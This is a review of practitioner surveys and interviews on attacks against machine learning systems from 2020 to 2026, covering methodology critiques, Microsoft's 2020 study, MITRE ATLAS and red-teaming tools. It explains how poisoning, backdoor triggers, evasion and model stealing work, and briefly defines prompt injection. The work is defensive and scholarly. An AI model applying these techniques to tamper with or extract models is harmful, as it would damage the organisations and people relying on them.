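# What industry practitioners say about attacks on machine learning: surveys and interviews, 2020 to 2026

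## The attacks in question and what a practitioner survey can measure

Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. To build a machine learning system, engineers collect past examples and run a training program that adjusts a model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit those examples. The company then runs the finished model on new cases. Someone who can tamper with the examples, or choose what the finished model receives, may be able to steer its outputs without breaking into any computer.

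In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Far fewer studies examine what companies think of these attacks, and the first, in 2020, was based on interviews at 28 organisations. Participants in these studies are practitioners, meaning anyone who builds, deploys, secures or manages machine learning in an organisation.

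### Six attacks and what the attacker must reach

Some notation helps distinguish the attacks. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a questionnaire study of 139 practitioners, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) write the model as a function $f$ with parameters $\omega$. Training chooses $\omega$ so that $f(X,\omega)$ matches the correct answers, or labels, $Y$ for the training inputs $X$. After training, the company hopes that $f(X_t,\omega)$ will also be close to the correct label $Y_t$ for a new input $X_t$.

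In **evasion**, the attacker alters the input but not the model, so that $f(X_t^*,\omega) \neq Y_t$. For example, a spammer might pad an advertisement with innocent words until the filter lets it through. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In image research the alteration is often too small for a person to notice, but evasion does not have to be subtle.

How the attacker finds the right alteration depends on what she knows. With white-box access, she has the model's parameters and can calculate which small change will move the output furthest. With black-box access, she can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, though Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. She can also train a substitute model, develop an attack on it, and try that attack on the real target. A threat model is a description of what the attacker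 knows, can change and wants, and many disagreements between academics and practitioners are about threat models.

A **physical attack** is evasion carried out by altering an object or scene that a sensor observes. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign. The attacker needs no access to the digital image, but the alteration has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting and the limits of the camera.

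**Poisoning** happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with some of the training examples or their labels to make the model worse or biased, either overall or on a few chosen cases. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam classifier. The classifier kept learning from new mail, so anyone who could send a message could contribute to its training data. Poisoning is harder, but still possible, when the attacker can supply examples but somebody else labels them.

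A **backdoor** is a hidden pattern, usually planted through training, that triggers an output of the attacker's choice. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) explained it to their interviewees with a classifier that tells cats from dogs but labels any picture containing a smiley as a cat. The classifier's output on pictures without the smiley does not reveal the backdoor. The attacker has to alter the training data and later the input, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires control of both. Someone who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor, which matters to firms that pay others to train their models.

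The remaining two attacks extract information from a finished model. In **model stealing**, the attacker copies a model's behaviour without consent, usually by querying it many times. A rival of a house-valuation website might submit thousands of addresses and train its own model on the valuations. The copy must perform similarly to the original but doesn't need the same parameters. **Membership inference** means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. If the data came from patients with a rare disease, a positive result implies that the person has the disease. Training reduces a model's error on the records it trains on, so one common method is to submit the record, measure the error, and guess that the record was in the training data if the error falls below a threshold.

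Suppose a bank uses a model to score card payments for fraud. It retrains the model every month on recent payments, and treats a payment as legitimate unless a customer disputes it. It also shares its fraud scores with large merchants.

| Attack | When it strikes | What the attacker must reach | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After deployment | The input; queries or parameters make it easier | A thief splits a purchase into amounts that the model tends to pass |
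| Physical attack | After deployment | An object in front of a sensor | No route, since the model reads payment records and has no camera |
| Poisoning | Training | Some training data or labels | A gang makes suspicious-looking payments between its own accounts and never disputes them |
| Backdoor | Training, then deployment | Training data or code, then the input | The gang gives all those payments the same odd amount, and later charges that amount to stolen cards |
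| Model stealing | After deployment | Queries and their answers | A merchant trains its own model on the bank's scores |
| Membership inference | After deployment | Queries, plus the record in question | Someone holding a payment record tests whether it was in the bank's training data |

### Security, safety and ordinary break-ins

A fraudulent payment could get past the bank's model in several ways. A thief may have shaped the payment to get through, which is evasion. Holiday shopping may have changed everyone's spending and left the model out of date. An intruder with a stolen password may have switched off the alerts. Only the first case falls under AML. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures such as plain inaccuracy from the field, and they leave attacks on the surrounding computers to ordinary cybersecurity, which covers phishing, malware, stolen credentials and other attacks that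 do not depend on how a model learns.

Grosse and colleagues use the word security for failures that an attacker causes and safety for failures that occur without one. Respondents often merge the two. As a precedent, Grosse and colleagues cite Gross and Rosson, who found in 2007 that ordinary computer users did not separate system failures from outside attacks. Gross and Rosson considered this a reasonable simplification for consumers, but it is less reasonable for people answering a survey about attacks. Respondents may still be unable to tell the two apart, because a model's output doesn't show intent. A misread road sign, for example, produces the same log entry whether the cause was mud or an attacker's sticker. Respondents can therefore report accidents as attacks or dismiss attacks as model error.

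### Five quantities, one bank

*Concern* is how relevant or worrying a respondent says an attack is. Grosse and colleagues described each attack in two sentences, without its technical name, and offered four answers from "irrelevant" to "very relevant", with separate options for people who did not know or did not understand the scenario. They then asked for the reason. The bank's lead data scientist ticks "not very relevant" for everything, because no outsider has ever seen the model. The researchers also asked respondents how high they rated the risk of falling victim to an attack within twelve months. This forecast can differ from concern, since a hospital may find membership inference highly relevant and still think it unlikely this year.

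*Reported circumvention* is a respondent's statement that someone or something got round their AI system. This questionnaire asked, "Did you already experience a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems?" The question doesn't mention an attacker. The data scientist answers yes, more than four times, because fraud slips past the model every week. Her colleague in the security department, who counts only cases with evidence that somebody had probed the model, would answer no. A "no" is ambiguous, because it covers firms that nobody attacked, firms that did not notice and firms that would rather not tell. Grosse and colleagues call this quantity "threat exposure", which a reader could easily take to mean how open a system is to attack.

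That openness is the *attack surface*, meaning the data, models and outputs that an outsider can reach. Anyone with a card can send the bank's model a payment and see whether it goes through, and undisputed payments become part of next month's training data. The model is therefore widely exposed to evasion and also exposed to poisoning, however relevant the data scientist thinks these attacks are. Respondents' opinions are least useful for measuring the attack surface, because a diagram of the system would show most of it. The questionnaire had no direct question about who could reach a company's data or query its models, and the subject came up only when respondents explained their ratings.

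A *mitigation* is any measure that makes an attack harder or less damaging, whether or not the company adopted it for that purpose. The bank has analysts who check doubtful payments, a cap on attempts per card, and the monthly retraining. It introduced these to reduce losses and keep the model accurate, but each also hinders some attackers. Retraining can stop last month's evasion trick from working, though it also gives a poisoner a new opportunity every month. Bieringer and colleagues counted such measures as defences. Grosse and colleagues gave respondents a checklist that included documentation, guidelines, fail-safe plans, human review, incident response and security testing, and used the number of boxes ticked in their statistics. A bank that ticked five might have nothing that stops a thief from tuning payments, so the count measures activity more than protection.

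The last quantity is *staff or budget assigned* to protecting models. The bank employs forty people in security, but none of their job descriptions includes attacks on models, and there is no budget line for defending against them. A survey could easily ask about this, and the answer would probably be harder to inflate than a rating, but the questionnaire's 32 questions cover only the number of employees, not the people or money assigned to protecting models.

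So the same bank reports little concern, frequent circumvention and several mitigations, but has a wide attack surface and no budget for the problem. Quoting only one of these figures can make the bank look complacent, under heavy attack or well prepared, depending on which is chosen.

### What interviews can establish

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher works from a prepared list of topics but follows up on whatever the interviewee raises. Bieringer and colleagues held fifteen such interviews, averaging about 40 minutes. Participants described a project, drew its pipeline (the chain of steps from data to deployed model) on a shared digital whiteboard, and talked about threats to it. The interviewers showed them descriptions of particular attacks only after that. The order matters because people who have just read about an attack such as poisoning are more likely to see it in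 their own projects.

Afterwards the researchers code the transcripts: they attach short labels, such as "doubting attacker", to passages, group the labels into categories, and relate the categories to their research questions. Two people code the same material so that the labels do not rest on one reader's judgement. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

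where $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the coders agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. Say two coders go through 100 passages, each applies a certain label to ten, and they agree on 90. That sounds excellent. But two people labelling ten passages at random would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

Bieringer and colleagues treat kappa values above 0.61 as good and reached 0.71 for transcripts and 0.85 for drawings. In the questionnaire study, where the coders worked on short written answers, kappa ranged from 0.53 to 0.79. It fell below 0.61 for the reasons people gave for dismissing membership inference and model stealing, so counts of those reasons are less reliable. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the coders' interpretations are right. Bieringer and Grosse did the initial coding in both studies, and colleagues who have discussed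 the same material for years may well share blind spots.

Fifteen interviews are good for finding out what beliefs practitioners hold, but they can't show how common each belief is. If one practitioner in ten holds some view, the chance that at least one of fifteen randomly chosen people holds it is $1 - 0.9^{15}$, about 79%. Bieringer and colleagues stopped recruiting at fifteen partly because new topics had stopped appearing after the eighth interview, a point known as saturation. But if five of fifteen randomly chosen participants expressed a belief, the true share of practitioners who hold it could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 62%. The actual participants were not chosen at random, and seven of them shared an employer with another participant. Bieringer and colleagues say the sample is too small for general statements about application areas.

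### What questionnaires add, and who fills them in

A questionnaire puts the same questions to many more people, which makes it possible to compare groups. If 139 respondents were sampled at random, a share near one half would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Grosse and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed between 67 and 97 participants, depending on the analysis, for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Questionnaire answers have less depth, because researchers can't ask a respondent what she meant by "data security".

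Rating scales are also hard to interpret, because "very relevant" ranks above "relevant" by no fixed distance and some people rate everything highly. To help detect the second problem, Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. A respondent who rates this as highly as the real attacks is probably not judging each one separately. The researchers also began with an open question about security challenges, before naming any attack. They could not randomise the order of the attacks, so tiredness may have lowered the ratings of later ones.

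The larger weakness is that both studies used convenience samples, drawn from people the researchers could reach and persuade. Bieringer and colleagues approached two multinationals, which refused after internal risk assessments, and ended up with companies of fewer than 200 employees. Grosse and colleagues recruited first through personal contacts and then through online communities. One of these was for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models, whose users presumably know more about AML than most engineers do. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt that they lacked the knowledge or exposure, or that the topic did not matter in their area. Leaving out such people would make the profession look more concerned than it is.

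A margin of error does not account for any of this, and recruiting another thousand volunteers through the same channels would not correct it. Grosse and colleagues compared their respondents with a survey of more than 25,000 users of Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and found a rough match in age, gender and education. That is somewhat reassuring, but a sample can match on all three and still consist largely of people who were already interested in security.

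## 2020: The first interviews, with 28 organisations

In February 2020, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft published the first of these studies, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. It reports on interviews with 28 organisations about how they protected their machine learning systems from attack. The interviews take up only the first part of the paper. The rest examines which ordinary software security practices machine learning still lacked.

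### Who took part

Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were small or medium-sized. Kumar and colleagues counted 22 in security-sensitive fields: cybersecurity, healthcare, government, consulting and finance. The other six worked in social media analytics, publishing, agriculture, urban planning, food processing and translation. Most of the 28 were based in the United States or Europe. All had fairly mature machine learning projects, and none was a start-up.

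At each organisation, the interviewers wanted to speak to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. In some organisations one person did both jobs, so the interviewers spoke to between 28 and 56 people in total. Every table gives the number of organisations, not people, and Kumar and colleagues don't explain what they recorded when two people from the same organisation disagreed.

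Sixteen organisations built their models with frameworks such as Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch, which are free software libraries that handle the mathematics of training. Ten bought machine learning as a service, sending data to models run by a provider such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Two built their systems from scratch.

The paper includes no list of questions, no account of how Microsoft found the organisations, and no procedure for turning conversations into counts, so readers can't check the coding as they can with Bieringer and colleagues' later interviews. Microsoft also sold the kind of service that ten of the organisations used, and some interviewees may have been talking to their own supplier.

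The sample leans heavily towards people who work in security. A random sample of companies would probably have been even less prepared, so this bias strengthens the paper's main conclusion that organisations were unprepared. It is much harder to guess how the bias affected which attacks people worried about.

### Twenty-eight call it important, six would staff it

All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business. Only five said they had a working knowledge of AML, and three said they were securing their machine learning systems. Six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Kumar and colleagues don't report whether the same few organisations make up all three groups.

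Interviewees focused mostly on ordinary attacks. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the top threats and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Another interviewee called attacks on ordinary software a "known unknown" and attacks on models an "unknown unknown".

Many security analysts also expected the algorithms in Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch to be already battle-tested and secure against manipulation. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this belief came from ordinary software, where analysts assume that a library from Google or Facebook has been through security testing. That assumption doesn't carry over well to machine learning, because testing can find bugs in a library's code, but evasion and poisoning work even when the code does what its programmers intended.

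Organisations that bought machine learning as a service tended to leave security to the provider, and one said it expected "robust algorithms and platforms". A provider can make its model harder to fool, but the customer still decides who may send inputs and how the outputs are used. One machine learning engineer didn't expect any system to be immune to spoofing, but wanted to know how it would fail and what the worst outcome could be.

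The study gives no figure for attacks that the 28 organisations had encountered. Kumar and colleagues write that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had faced "some degree of adversarial attacks", but three of the four works they cite are demonstrations by researchers that such attacks are possible. These cover objects that fool an image classifier, music that interferes with a voice assistant, and Tesla's Autopilot. Only the fourth covers an attack by outsiders on a product in public use, the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft suspended in 2016 after users steered it into posting offensive messages.

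### The top attack

The interviewers went through eleven attacks from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that Kumar had written with other colleagues, and asked each organisation to choose the single attack that would affect it most.

| Attack | Organisations choosing it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoor | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
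| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Physical adversarial examples | 0 |
| Reprogramming the system | 0 |
| Malicious provider recovering training data | 0 |
| Attack on the machine learning supply chain | 0 |
| Exploiting software dependencies | 0 |

Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data from a model's outputs, for example an approximate face from a face recognition system. Reprogramming makes a model do a job its owner never intended. A supply-chain attack tampers with a model or component before the customer receives it. The last row covers ordinary bugs in the libraries a model runs on.

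The column adds up to 29, although 28 organisations had one choice each. The paper's list of organisation types also adds up to 29, with 23 in the security-sensitive fields instead of 22. The list includes no retailer, although Kumar and colleagues quote one. Perhaps they counted one organisation under two headings. Poisoning would still be first after correcting an error of one, but the order of the attacks with two to four votes could change.

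Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because of Tay. A financial technology company that used machine learning to recommend products said it was worried about an "inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay". This explanation fits the way the interviewers asked the question. Few organisations knew much about AML, so most were choosing from a list the interviewers had just gone through with them, and a famous example is easy to remember. The interviewers may also have encouraged the choice. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Lets Orgs Test AI Systems* (2021), Microsoft called data poisoning the greatest threat to machine learning in its own guide for developers. Still, poisoning ranked high again in Grosse and colleagues' questionnaire, which had different researchers and respondents.

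The table doesn't support Kumar and colleagues' statement that organisations cared most about attacks that could breach privacy. Model inversion and membership inference, the only two privacy attacks that anyone chose, have seven votes between them, while poisoning alone has ten. Kumar and colleagues do quote a bank that wanted to protect client and employee data but had no plan for doing so. The interviewees may have talked about privacy more than their votes reflect, but the paper has no count of that.

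Adversarial examples received only two votes, which is also surprising because ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies. Getting malware past a detector is evasion, and such companies deal with it constantly. One possible reason is that the paper describes the category using research on tiny changes to images, so a malware analyst may not have connected it with her own work.

Nobody chose physical attacks, such as stickers on road signs. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this may be because their interviewees had no physical products such as cars or drones. The result is therefore very weak evidence of what carmakers think. They also report that the idea "resonated with the respondents". The votes don't measure this interest, since respondents could choose only one attack and one that everyone ranked second would also have received zero votes. Even with a random sample of 28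 organisations, zero votes would be compatible with about one organisation in ten putting physical attacks first.

None of the 28 organisations put attacks through the supply chain or software dependencies first, although 26 of them relied on frameworks or services that someone else had made. This matches the analysts' belief that the suppliers had taken care of security. It may also be partly because categories in the list overlapped. The paper cites the same research, on backdoors in models that customers obtain from others, for both the backdoor and the supply-chain category. An organisation worried about such backdoors could therefore have chosen either, and four organisations chose backdoors.

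### How 22 of 25 became 25 of 28

Kumar and colleagues write in their introduction that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. In their findings, the figure is 22 of 25, because three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer, and the accompanying table lists 22 noes and three yeses. They seem to have counted the three missing answers as noes in the introduction, but they may instead have confused the number of organisations that answered with the number that said no. Both figures remain in the third and latest version of the paper.

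The two figures are almost the same as percentages, 89% and 88%. But nobody knows how the three government bodies would have answered, so the share among all 28 could be anywhere from 79% to 89%, and the introduction gives the top of that range as the result. The wording also differs, since the question above the table is whether the organisation secures its machine learning systems today, while the text is about having the right tools. A company that reviews doubtful cases by hand and limits queries could say that it secures its systems but lacks the right tools.

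Later publications repeated the larger number, 25 of 28. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), a blog post from October of that year, used it and called all 28 "businesses", although they included government bodies and non-profits. The Hacker News (2020) quoted the post the same month. In May 2021 Microsoft used the figure again to introduce a testing tool, and Windows Central's *Microsoft open-sources tool that helps secure AI and machine learning* repeated it. The Global Risk Institute then wrote that 25 of 28 firms "did not have protections" against adversarial attacks. That wording is closer to the question in the table, but only 22 organisations in the table answered no. None of these statements mentions the three organisations that didn't answer.

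The October post also turned one analyst's remark in the paper, that AML looks futuristic, into something security analysts "generally believe". Microsoft then objected that attacks on machine learning systems were increasing. Its examples were the first entry for a machine learning component of a commercial system in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability notice from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Both record weaknesses that an attacker could use, not how many attacks took place, so they don't show whether the analyst was wrong about her own company.

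### What ordinary software security already had

Kumar and colleagues compared machine learning with the Security Development Lifecycle and listed twelve gaps. Microsoft developed the Lifecycle, a set of security practices, after the Code Red worm exploited a one-line error in its web server software in July 2001. In January 2002 the company stopped developing new software for two months while security experts and developers fixed known bugs together. Kumar and colleagues cite figures showing that reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software. Some 122 organisations had adopted some form of the process by 2020.

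The first was a catalogue of attacks. Security analysts look up ordinary attacks in ATT&CK, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains. An entry describes a technique, the groups known to use it and ways of detecting it. Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to register new attacks on machine learning in ATT&CK too, so that an analyst could find poisoning and phishing in the same place.

Machine learning systems also produced hardly any logs for analysts to examine. An operating system, by contrast, records events such as the start of a program and forwards them to a central monitoring system, where analysts look for anything unusual. The paper proposed listing the attacks that would hurt the organisation, carrying them out, and checking that each one leaves a trace in the logs. At the fraud-scoring bank, for example, an attempt to steal the model might show up as one merchant requesting far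 more scores than it has customers.

In red teaming, an independent team attacks a system by any means it can find. Kumar and colleagues treat risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. Developers can work out the impact of an attack without carrying it out, but they need a red team to find out how likely it is to succeed. Kumar and colleagues knew of only one company, Facebook, that had set up a red team for AI.

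A flaw found in ordinary software gets a CVE number and a severity score, and companies can scan their machines for it. Nobody had worked out how to score a flaw in a model, and an organisation that read about a new attack could not scan its own models for the weakness. A security team can respond to ransomware by finding the infected machines and disconnecting them, but a model often feeds its outputs into several other systems, so it is hard to tell how far the damage has spread or what to switch off.

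Repairing a model is also difficult. A company can't easily suspend a model that already runs on its customers' devices, the way Microsoft suspended Tay. Retraining may not help either, because an attack developed on one model often works on another. Kumar and colleagues saw no clear way to check that a "patched" model had lost the old weakness and still performed as well as before.

### What followed

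The catalogue came first, in October 2020, when Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with contributions from 11 organisations. Microsoft used the interviews to argue for it. The matrix had the same layout as ATT&CK but was a separate document. While compiling it, Microsoft had learned two things that make the interview results harder to interpret. Attackers combined phishing and other ordinary techniques with attacks on the model, so the analyst who worried about phishing instead of AML may have been describing the first part of the same attack. Model stealing was also usually a step towards evasion, but organisations had to choose between the two in the interviews.

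In June 2021 the matrix became ATLAS, a public website that MITRE (2021) launched with 30 techniques and 13 case studies. By September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The May 2026 release has 101 techniques in MITRE's data file (2026), or about 170 with sub-techniques included, as in CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. The EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff, counts 57 case studies and 35 mitigations.

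These numbers show how much people have documented, not how often attacks happen. A technique can enter the catalogue on laboratory evidence alone, so since September 2025 MITRE has given each technique a maturity level. The first level, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that sorts the catalogue by these levels. An analyst who finds AML futuristic can now use it to separate the attacks that researchers have only tried in the laboratory from the rest.

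ATLAS now comes out monthly. Sixteen companies, including five banks, contributed to its latest phase, which added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and produced a first rapid report on an emerging incident. Cunningham and Dotter single out language models and agents, meaning AI systems that make decisions and take actions with little human oversight, as an area of growth. NIST is also focusing on agents. In November 2026 it published a draft successor to the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues that concentrates on attacks on agents, with comments due by 18 December (NIST, 2026).

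Kumar and colleagues had preferred a single catalogue to two, but that took much longer. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, added AI-focused techniques to the part that covers company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). According to a Japanese trade report, they include prompt injection, in which text placed in a language model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions, and data theft through AI agents (三村, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, 2026).

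For red teaming, Microsoft released Counterfit in May 2021, a free command-line program that runs published evasion and model-stealing attacks against a model, wherever it is hosted. Microsoft's own red team used it on the company's products. Counterfit logs the tester's own attacks, whereas the 2020 paper had called for logs that would let a security team spot attacks by others. In December 2021, Microsoft released a framework for assessing AI security risks. Its *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) reported that organisations of all sizes had downloaded Counterfit, though downloads are weak evidence that anyone tests models regularly.

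By October 2020, Microsoft had published a "bug bar", a set of rules for ranking reported attacks on machine learning by severity. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* refers security teams to it for triage, or deciding which reports need attention first. Triage comes before working out how far the damage from a compromised model has spread and containing it, the two steps that Kumar and colleagues found hardest.

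## 2021–2022: How practitioners understand attacks on their own models

Microsoft's interviewers asked organisations to choose from a list of eleven attacks, which produced a ranking but didn't show how respondents thought an attack on their own system would work. Bieringer and colleagues studied this through practitioners' mental models, a term from cognitive science for the simplified picture of a system that people use to predict what it will do. For example, a developer who doesn't picture outsiders' data entering training won't expect poisoning, even if she knows the word.

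*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a May 2021 preprint by Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, described four ways in which practitioners' thinking varied. The final version, from a conference on usable security in August 2022, has two main findings instead. Practitioners mix attacks on machine learning with ordinary cybersecurity, and they think about whole workflows, while researchers study a single model.

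### Fifteen people and a whiteboard

Two multinationals, each with more than 140,000 employees, refused to take part. The researchers then searched public databases of start-ups, wrote to people who worked there, and offered a €20 voucher. Their fifteen participants, eight of them managers, came from eleven European companies in fields such as healthcare, retail and cybersecurity.

The participants knew machine learning well. On a quiz based on job interview questions, they answered an average of 6.6 out of 8 correctly, compared with 2.7 expected from guessing. They knew much less about attacks. Most had heard of the common ones, but only one person claimed to be familiar with any attack, which was evasion. This was a high bar, because "familiar" meant being able to write down the mathematics.

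After participants had drawn their pipelines, the interviewers asked where in the pipeline any security problems had started, what an attacker would want, and what countermeasures the company had. Last, they presented descriptions of evasion, poisoning (including backdoors) and membership inference. Participants said whether each attack was relevant to their project and, if so, added it to the drawing in a new colour. The colours distinguish the threats participants thought of themselves from those they added after a prompt. One participant had already drawn several attacks in red and added others in blue. Another drew a complete pipeline with no threats in it.

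The interviews probably took place from April to July 2020, although neither the preprint nor the 2022 paper confirms the year. The 2022 paper gives it as 2019, which can't be right. The interviews were held remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the researchers chose their attacks from Microsoft's study, which came out in February 2020. The year can't be 2021 either, because the preprint was out by 8 May 2021 and the interviews ran until July. The paper cites a Forbes list from April 2021 as a recruiting source, but this may be a link to a newer edition. If the interviews did take place in 2020, they record what practitioners thought a few months after Microsoft's study and before the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix came out that October.

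### Keys, packages and break-ins

An employee of a healthcare company, considering evasion, reasoned that an attacker would have to know how and where the company deployed its model, "and which keys we use". These are cryptographic keys or access tokens, so the employee had shifted from thinking about fooling the model to thinking about getting past a login. A colleague at the same company believed that membership inference would be possible only "if you break in". In the research literature, membership inference doesn't require a break-in, because the attacker uses the model's answers to her queries.

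Another participant was confused by the word "backdoor", which in ordinary security means a hidden way into a program or computer. The description the participant read used the example of the cat-and-dog classifier with its smiley, but the participant thought of "python modules that are somewhat wicked or have a backdoor", meaning malicious software packages, and linked the word to those modules in the drawing. A malicious package could plant a backdoor in a model by interfering with training, but the participant wrongly called this the only way, when a backdoor can also be planted through the training data.

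A participant in retail thought a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure. Bieringer and colleagues object that the poison would be in data uploaded by users, which the infrastructure is meant to accept.

To find out whether people used ideas from machine learning security and ordinary security interchangeably, the researchers counted how often labels for similar losses occurred together. "Model stealing" and "code breach" occurred together six times, and "code breach" appeared only once without "model stealing". One interviewee was very concerned about people stealing the company's models and training data but never said how they might do it. Other pairs overlapped much less. Eleven participants talked about data breaches and three about membership inference, but the two labels occurred together only twice. Evasion and poisoning had no obvious counterpart in ordinary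 security. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that the boundary between the two fields was vague but that participants did not treat them as one.

These examples come from a few workplaces. Two of the clearest are from people at the same healthcare company who had each been in their jobs for a year and a half or less. They may share a way of thinking common among practitioners, or they may just have been describing the same locked-down system.

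### The model as one step among many

A typical research paper on evasion measures how often altered inputs fool one trained model, but the participants drew much more than a model. Eleven of the fifteen presented their projects as a sequence of steps, and six described several pipelines or several uses of machine learning within a project. One explained that "the models are chained one after the other". Five drew the pipeline as part of a larger product. Twelve included components that the researchers hadn't expected, such as databases, data-capture equipment, and the computers that would run the finished model.

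The steps around a model can make an attack harder. Suppose the fraud-scoring bank runs payments through its model and has analysts look at the ones that pass. If a disguised payment has a 40% chance of fooling the model and, independently, a 25% chance of fooling the analysts, it has only a 10% chance of getting through. Testing the model alone would give a success rate of 40%. But each extra step is also another place to attack. For example, someone who can edit the bank's database of past payments can attack without sending the bank any payments.

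Some participants found it hard to turn this broad view into a specific threat. One who worked in cybersecurity described the threats as "like everywhere", both internal and external, and spoke of someone "trying to mess with the communication". Another said the countermeasures were "all in the API", the interface through which other programs use the model, and had to check the documentation before naming any. A participant in video surveillance also thought in workflows but was more specific, explaining that data from the cameras and on-site computers could go out to the company's server, while nothing on the internet could connect to it.

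### Defences that nobody adopted as defences

The interviews also produced counts of what people said about defences and attackers. The groups overlap, so they add up to more than fifteen.

| What participants said | Number out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Mentioned some defence | 13 |
| Mentioned an ordinary security defence | 13 |
| Mentioned a measure that hinders attacks on learning | 8 |
| Believed that they had working defences | 9 |
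| Doubted attackers' motives or abilities | 7 |
| Placed responsibility with someone else | 4 |
| Did not bring up attacks on learning until asked | 5 |
| Felt unsure about such attacks once asked | 6 |

Participants knew that ordinary defences such as passwords, encryption and sandboxing (running a program where it can't affect the rest of the computer) were for security. They often didn't know this about the measures that hinder attacks on learning. Three people had humans check the model's work for reasons unrelated to attackers, while two others knew that human checks also make an attack harder. Three used models whose decisions a person can interpret, but only one did so as a defence. Two retrained their models to improve them, and another two named retraining as a way to mitigate attacks.

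It is hard to say how much protection these accidental defences provide. One company collected the cases in which its model spread its confidence over several answers, and used them to train the next version. This could help against an attack that leaves the model uncertain, but would miss one that makes it confidently wrong. It might even help a poisoner, who could submit borderline inputs in the hope that they end up in the training data, though she would also have to influence how the company labels them. Bieringer and colleagues did not test how well such measures worked, so we don't know whether the nine people who believed in their defences were right.

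Participants more or less took ordinary threats for granted, but they wanted a reason to take attacks on machine learning seriously. One had "a hard time imagining" what an attacker might gain. A participant in healthcare couldn't see who would benefit from fooling the company's model. Of the four who placed responsibility elsewhere, one called the matter a "concern of the other teams", and another thought the client's systems were the more likely weak point. At a computer vision company where members of the public could upload images, a participant dismissed poisoning because the company had not seen much abuse so far, which is weak evidence if nobody was looking for attacks.

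A participant in cybersecurity, however, had seen "plenty of cases" of deliberate circumvention, with "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud using gaps in the AI or the processes". The participant thought the criminals probably didn't know what adversarial machine learning was or that they were doing it, and said they weren't working like scientists. This account explains why someone would attack a model, at least where there is money to steal, and shows that an attacker can get by on trial and error. It is weak evidence of how common such attacks are, because it comes from one person, gives no number of cases, and doesn't separate those that fooled a model from those that exploited a badly designed procedure. Bieringer and colleagues cite it as evidence that attacks happen in practice, but they also suggest that harmful ones may still be rare, given the other participants' lack of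 concern.

That lack of concern was tentative. Six people felt unsure once the interviewers raised the subject, though three of them had not mentioned it before and two had given it low priority. Some said afterwards that the interview had made them more aware, and many asked about defences.

### An awareness score for 83 practitioners

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports on an online questionnaire, run from July to October 2020, that was meant to measure how much a larger group of practitioners knew about such attacks. In a pilot, 41 people from AI-related companies and 32 students described in their own words the threats and protections they knew. The main questionnaire used four attacks and fourteen protective measures from their answers. The attacks were poisoning, evasion, model inversion and impersonation, in which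 an attacker gets the model to misidentify them as someone else. The questionnaire briefly explained each attack so that people who knew it by another name would recognise it.

The researchers advertised the questionnaire on their institutes' websites, on social media and in machine learning groups on Reddit and LinkedIn. They did not pay participants, to discourage people from clicking through it for the money. Of the 1,471 people who opened the questionnaire, 94 completed it. The researchers then excluded students, which left 83 participants.

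More than three quarters of the 83 respondents worked in Europe, and 49 had between one and three years' experience. Unlike the interviewees, most worked for companies with more than 200 employees. When asked where they applied machine learning, 48 ticked academic research, 39 industrial research and 38 industry, although people could tick several. The respondent quoted in the title, who had never thought about securing machine learning systems, went on to explain that they were "research oriented rather than production oriented", which makes the admission less alarming than the title suggests.

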